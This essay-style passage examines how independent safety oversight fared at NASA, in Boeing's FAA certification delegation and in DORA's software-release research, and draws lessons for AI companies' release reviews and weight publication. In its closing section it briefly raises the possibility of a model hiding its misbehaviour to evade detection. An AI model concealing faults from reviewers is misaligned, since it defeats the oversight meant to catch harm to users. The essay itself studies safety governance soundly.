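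After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the safety staff at its space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. Government auditors objected in 1990, but NASA did not centralise the funding. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a senior head of safety while research managers keep control of the chips and staff. One of OpenAI's best-known scientists led its Superalignment team, which still could not get the computing power it asked for.

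The board also blamed frequent reorganisations for reducing the safety budget and sending employees conflicting messages. NASA's shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including some safety work, to a single contractor. An outside safety panel reviewed the plan that November and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk. That three-year gap is a good reason not to judge OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation by its first few months.

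The clearest case of harm from a reorganisation involved a computer model called Crater, which estimated the damage from debris. A Boeing team in Huntington Beach, California, had always run Crater, but Boeing was moving the work to Houston. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The programme drew up a transition plan but did not complete it, and training for the replacements was uneven.

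Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects their modelling tool, Crater, was designed for. The engineers didn't ask the old team for help, and they misinterpreted the results. NASA had kept the function and identified the danger in advance, but the people who understood the tool's limits were no longer using it. Ali and colleagues' interviewees feared that reorganisations would cause the same kind of loss, though with much lower stakes.

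Independence would not have made the new engineers more experienced, but it might have helped with the next failure. Engineers assessing the debris wanted pictures of the wing. Managers refused because nobody had shown that there was a safety problem, but this was hard to show without pictures. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and were largely silent. Someone with a separate budget and the authority to order the pictures could have settled whether there was a problem.

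The board proposed an independent technical authority with more power than an ordinary safety office. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, wanted a permanent process because he doubted that managers would stay vigilant "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed" (SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*).

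The board based its proposal partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear programme separates technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Air Force launches that the Aerospace Corporation independently checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't control for other differences, such as the Air Force possibly having better rockets or more money. The board also chose its examples because they were successful, and an investigation that starts from an accident is likely to find fault with whatever structure was in place.

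NASA created a technical authority, first giving the power to individual experts paid from a general fund. In 2006 it began moving that power into the existing engineering departments, still outside the programme managers' chain of command. The pressure continued. In 2024 thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner capsule led NASA to bring its two astronauts home in another company's spacecraft. Investigators found that NASA's wish to have two different crew vehicles had influenced discussions of risk (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had also caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). He considered the failures of leadership more troubling than the hardware problems.

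An independent authority therefore needs continuing support. In its latest annual report, NASA's safety advisory panel asked for consistent standards, adequate resources, lasting support from leaders and protection from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The panel worried that staff departures and leadership changes were weakening NASA's oversight.

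### Boeing's employees who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has too few people to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on its behalf. Boeing pays the salaries of more than 1,000 of these employees, but when they perform these duties they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently. In effect, they are embedded safety staff with a legal power to refuse approval, which few reviewers at AI companies have.

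Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered a review of how well the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers was working. An expert panel spent a year conducting more than 250 interviews, analysing seven surveys and reading over 4,000 pages of company documents. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

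Boeing had already tried to protect these employees. In 2021 it separated the management of their unit from the design engineers and business divisions, and a year later it appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel found that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference but still allowed retaliation, especially through salaries and furlough rankings, which decide whom the company sends home first when work is short. An engineer's ordinary supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their certification work. Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Koenig (2024) emphasises their doubts about whether they could speak up without retaliation.

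The new reporting line did not always exist in practice. About two years after the restructuring, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite what the panel called an "on paper" change. The written procedures the panel reviewed also still described the old organisation. Whether an AI company reorganises to strengthen safety work or to speed up launches, outsiders may likewise learn little from its new organisation chart about whom a tester actually answers to.

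The panel also described how repeated reorganisation affected Boeing's human factors specialists, who help design aircraft that pilots can understand and control. When Boeing developed its 757 and 767 airliners, these specialists worked closely together in the Seattle area, and the panel considered their work the "gold standard". A series of decisions to reorganise, decentralise, shrink the workforce and move headquarters then reduced their influence. Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding this expertise. The panel did not separate the effects of reorganising from those of cutting staff, but the episode suggests that a company can gradually lose a safety discipline without deciding to abolish it.

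Changes meant to improve safety also caused confusion. Boeing kept revising its safety procedures, and it explained one new version of its main manual only as a "Major Rewrite". Many employees did not know which reporting system to use and preferred to tell their manager, but those reports did not always reach the formal system. If an AI company keeps replacing its safety framework, its staff may be similarly confused, even if each version is better than the last.

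An outside regulator is an incomplete safeguard because its managers can overrule a company's safety reviewers even when those reviewers have won the argument internally. FAA staff described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's certifying staff without consulting them. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

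The panel's evidence shows that pressure was possible and that employees felt it, but not how many unsafe designs were approved as a result. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, and Boeing gave it no figures on whether the company's reforms were working. Some employees also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which might have made them more guarded.

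### Frequent releases in ordinary software

Software offers the best evidence that speed and reliability can go together. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys people who develop software. It measures throughput (how quickly and how often a team delivers changes) and instability (failed releases and the unplanned work to fix them) (TechTarget's *Google DORA*). For most of the surveys' history, teams that released more often also tended to report a smaller share of failed releases and faster recoveries.

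The surveys also gave little support to outside approval boards, which authorise changes made by other teams. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and was not correlated with the rate of failed changes. DORA's 2019 report reached a similar conclusion. The researchers recommended automated tests and review by colleagues instead. These findings are probably the best argument for Meta's decision to stop requiring its assessors' approval for routine launches.

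The proposed explanation is that fast teams make small changes that they can easily reverse. Suppose a team has 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If it releases them all together, there is a 63% chance that something breaks, and if something does, the team has to search 100 changes for the cause. If it releases them one at a time, about one release in 100 fails. The team knows at once which change caused the failure and can undo it while the other 99 stay in place. An approval board can make small releases harder, because changes pile up while they wait for its next meeting.

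But in both cases the team ships one faulty change on average, so its failure rate falls from 63% to 1% without any improvement in the code. Users still benefit, because each failure is shorter and affects less of the product. This matters when the failure is a web page that won't load for ten minutes, but it helps much less if ten minutes is enough to do permanent damage.

The surveys have other weaknesses. The same person usually reports both the team's speed and its failures, so a proud or optimistic respondent may make both look good. A team with poor monitoring may report few failures because it does not notice them. Engineers' skill may explain both quick releases and few mistakes, in which case telling a weaker team to release more often would not help. Approval boards may be more common at banks and other companies with old, fragile systems, which would make the boards look less useful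 than they are.

DORA's definition of failure is also narrower than the one a safety reviewer needs. If a social network releases a feature that helps strangers find teenagers, DORA would count the release as a success as long as the feature runs without a fault. An approval board might have stopped that feature even if it does nothing to prevent outages.

The spread of AI coding tools has weakened the link between speed and stability. In 2024 DORA found that teams using more AI had lower throughput and more instability. The next edition, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. AI use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with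 more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) attributes this to teams adapting for speed while "their underlying systems have not yet evolved to safely manage AI-accelerated development".

Records taken directly from companies' software tools avoid some of the problems with surveys. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses such records to show that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more batches of code, while their organisations delivered no faster overall. Faros sells tools for this kind of measurement, so it has an interest in finding problems that surveys miss. Still, a bottleneck in review and testing would produce results like these.

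More recent figures are more alarming but harder to interpret. The blogger 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, cites a DORA report from 2026 in which incidents per batch of code rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. Both figures could describe the same teams over the same period only if the number of batches fell by more than half, and AI tools usually increase it. The two figures probably come from different samples or definitions. The same report apparently assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% once a company adopts AI. If a team also went from 100 releases to 200, it would have 12 failures instead of 5.

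### Which conditions apply to AI models

The four fields differ in whether anyone can undo a release, how soon failures appear, and who outside the organisation can prevent one.

| Release | Can anyone undo it? | When do failures appear? | Who outside can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Sales can stop, but patients may already be harmed | Often after years of use | FDA |
| Shuttle launch | No | Within the mission | No regulator; NASA made the decision |
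| New airliner | Regulators can ground it, but only after a crash or a warning | Rare faults may take years | FAA, which delegates much of the work |
| Small website change | Usually, and quickly | Often within minutes or hours | Usually nobody |

AI releases can resemble any of these. A change to a chatbot's instructions is much like a website change because it can be reversed. xAI removed the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts after 16 hours. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also go back to the previous version, although this does not recover data that the model has helped somebody steal. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy and the company cannot recall it. Publishing weights is therefore closer to a shuttle launch, and DORA's findings are of little use in deciding how fast to do it.

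Some failures also take much longer to appear than others. Users noticed Grok's offensive posts within hours, but Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. Frequent small releases help a company find faults that appear quickly, but they can make slower ones worse. If a fault takes six months to find and the company releases a model every six weeks, four more models may have it by then. A model that hides its misbehaviour could take even longer to catch.

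Outside bodies have less power over AI releases than over drugs or airliners. No law requires a regulator to approve every new model before its release, and METR can criticise a company's safety case but cannot block a launch. The company's own reviewers are therefore more often the last people able to stop a dangerous release, so it matters more that their budget and pay do not depend on the people who want to release the model.

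A company could reasonably let product teams release small, reversible changes on their own and require independent approval before it publishes weights or gives a model a dangerous new ability. Someone would still have to decide which category each release belongs in. At Meta, that decision depends heavily on how the product team describes its own product. The Columbia board would have given the decision to people with no responsibility for the schedule.
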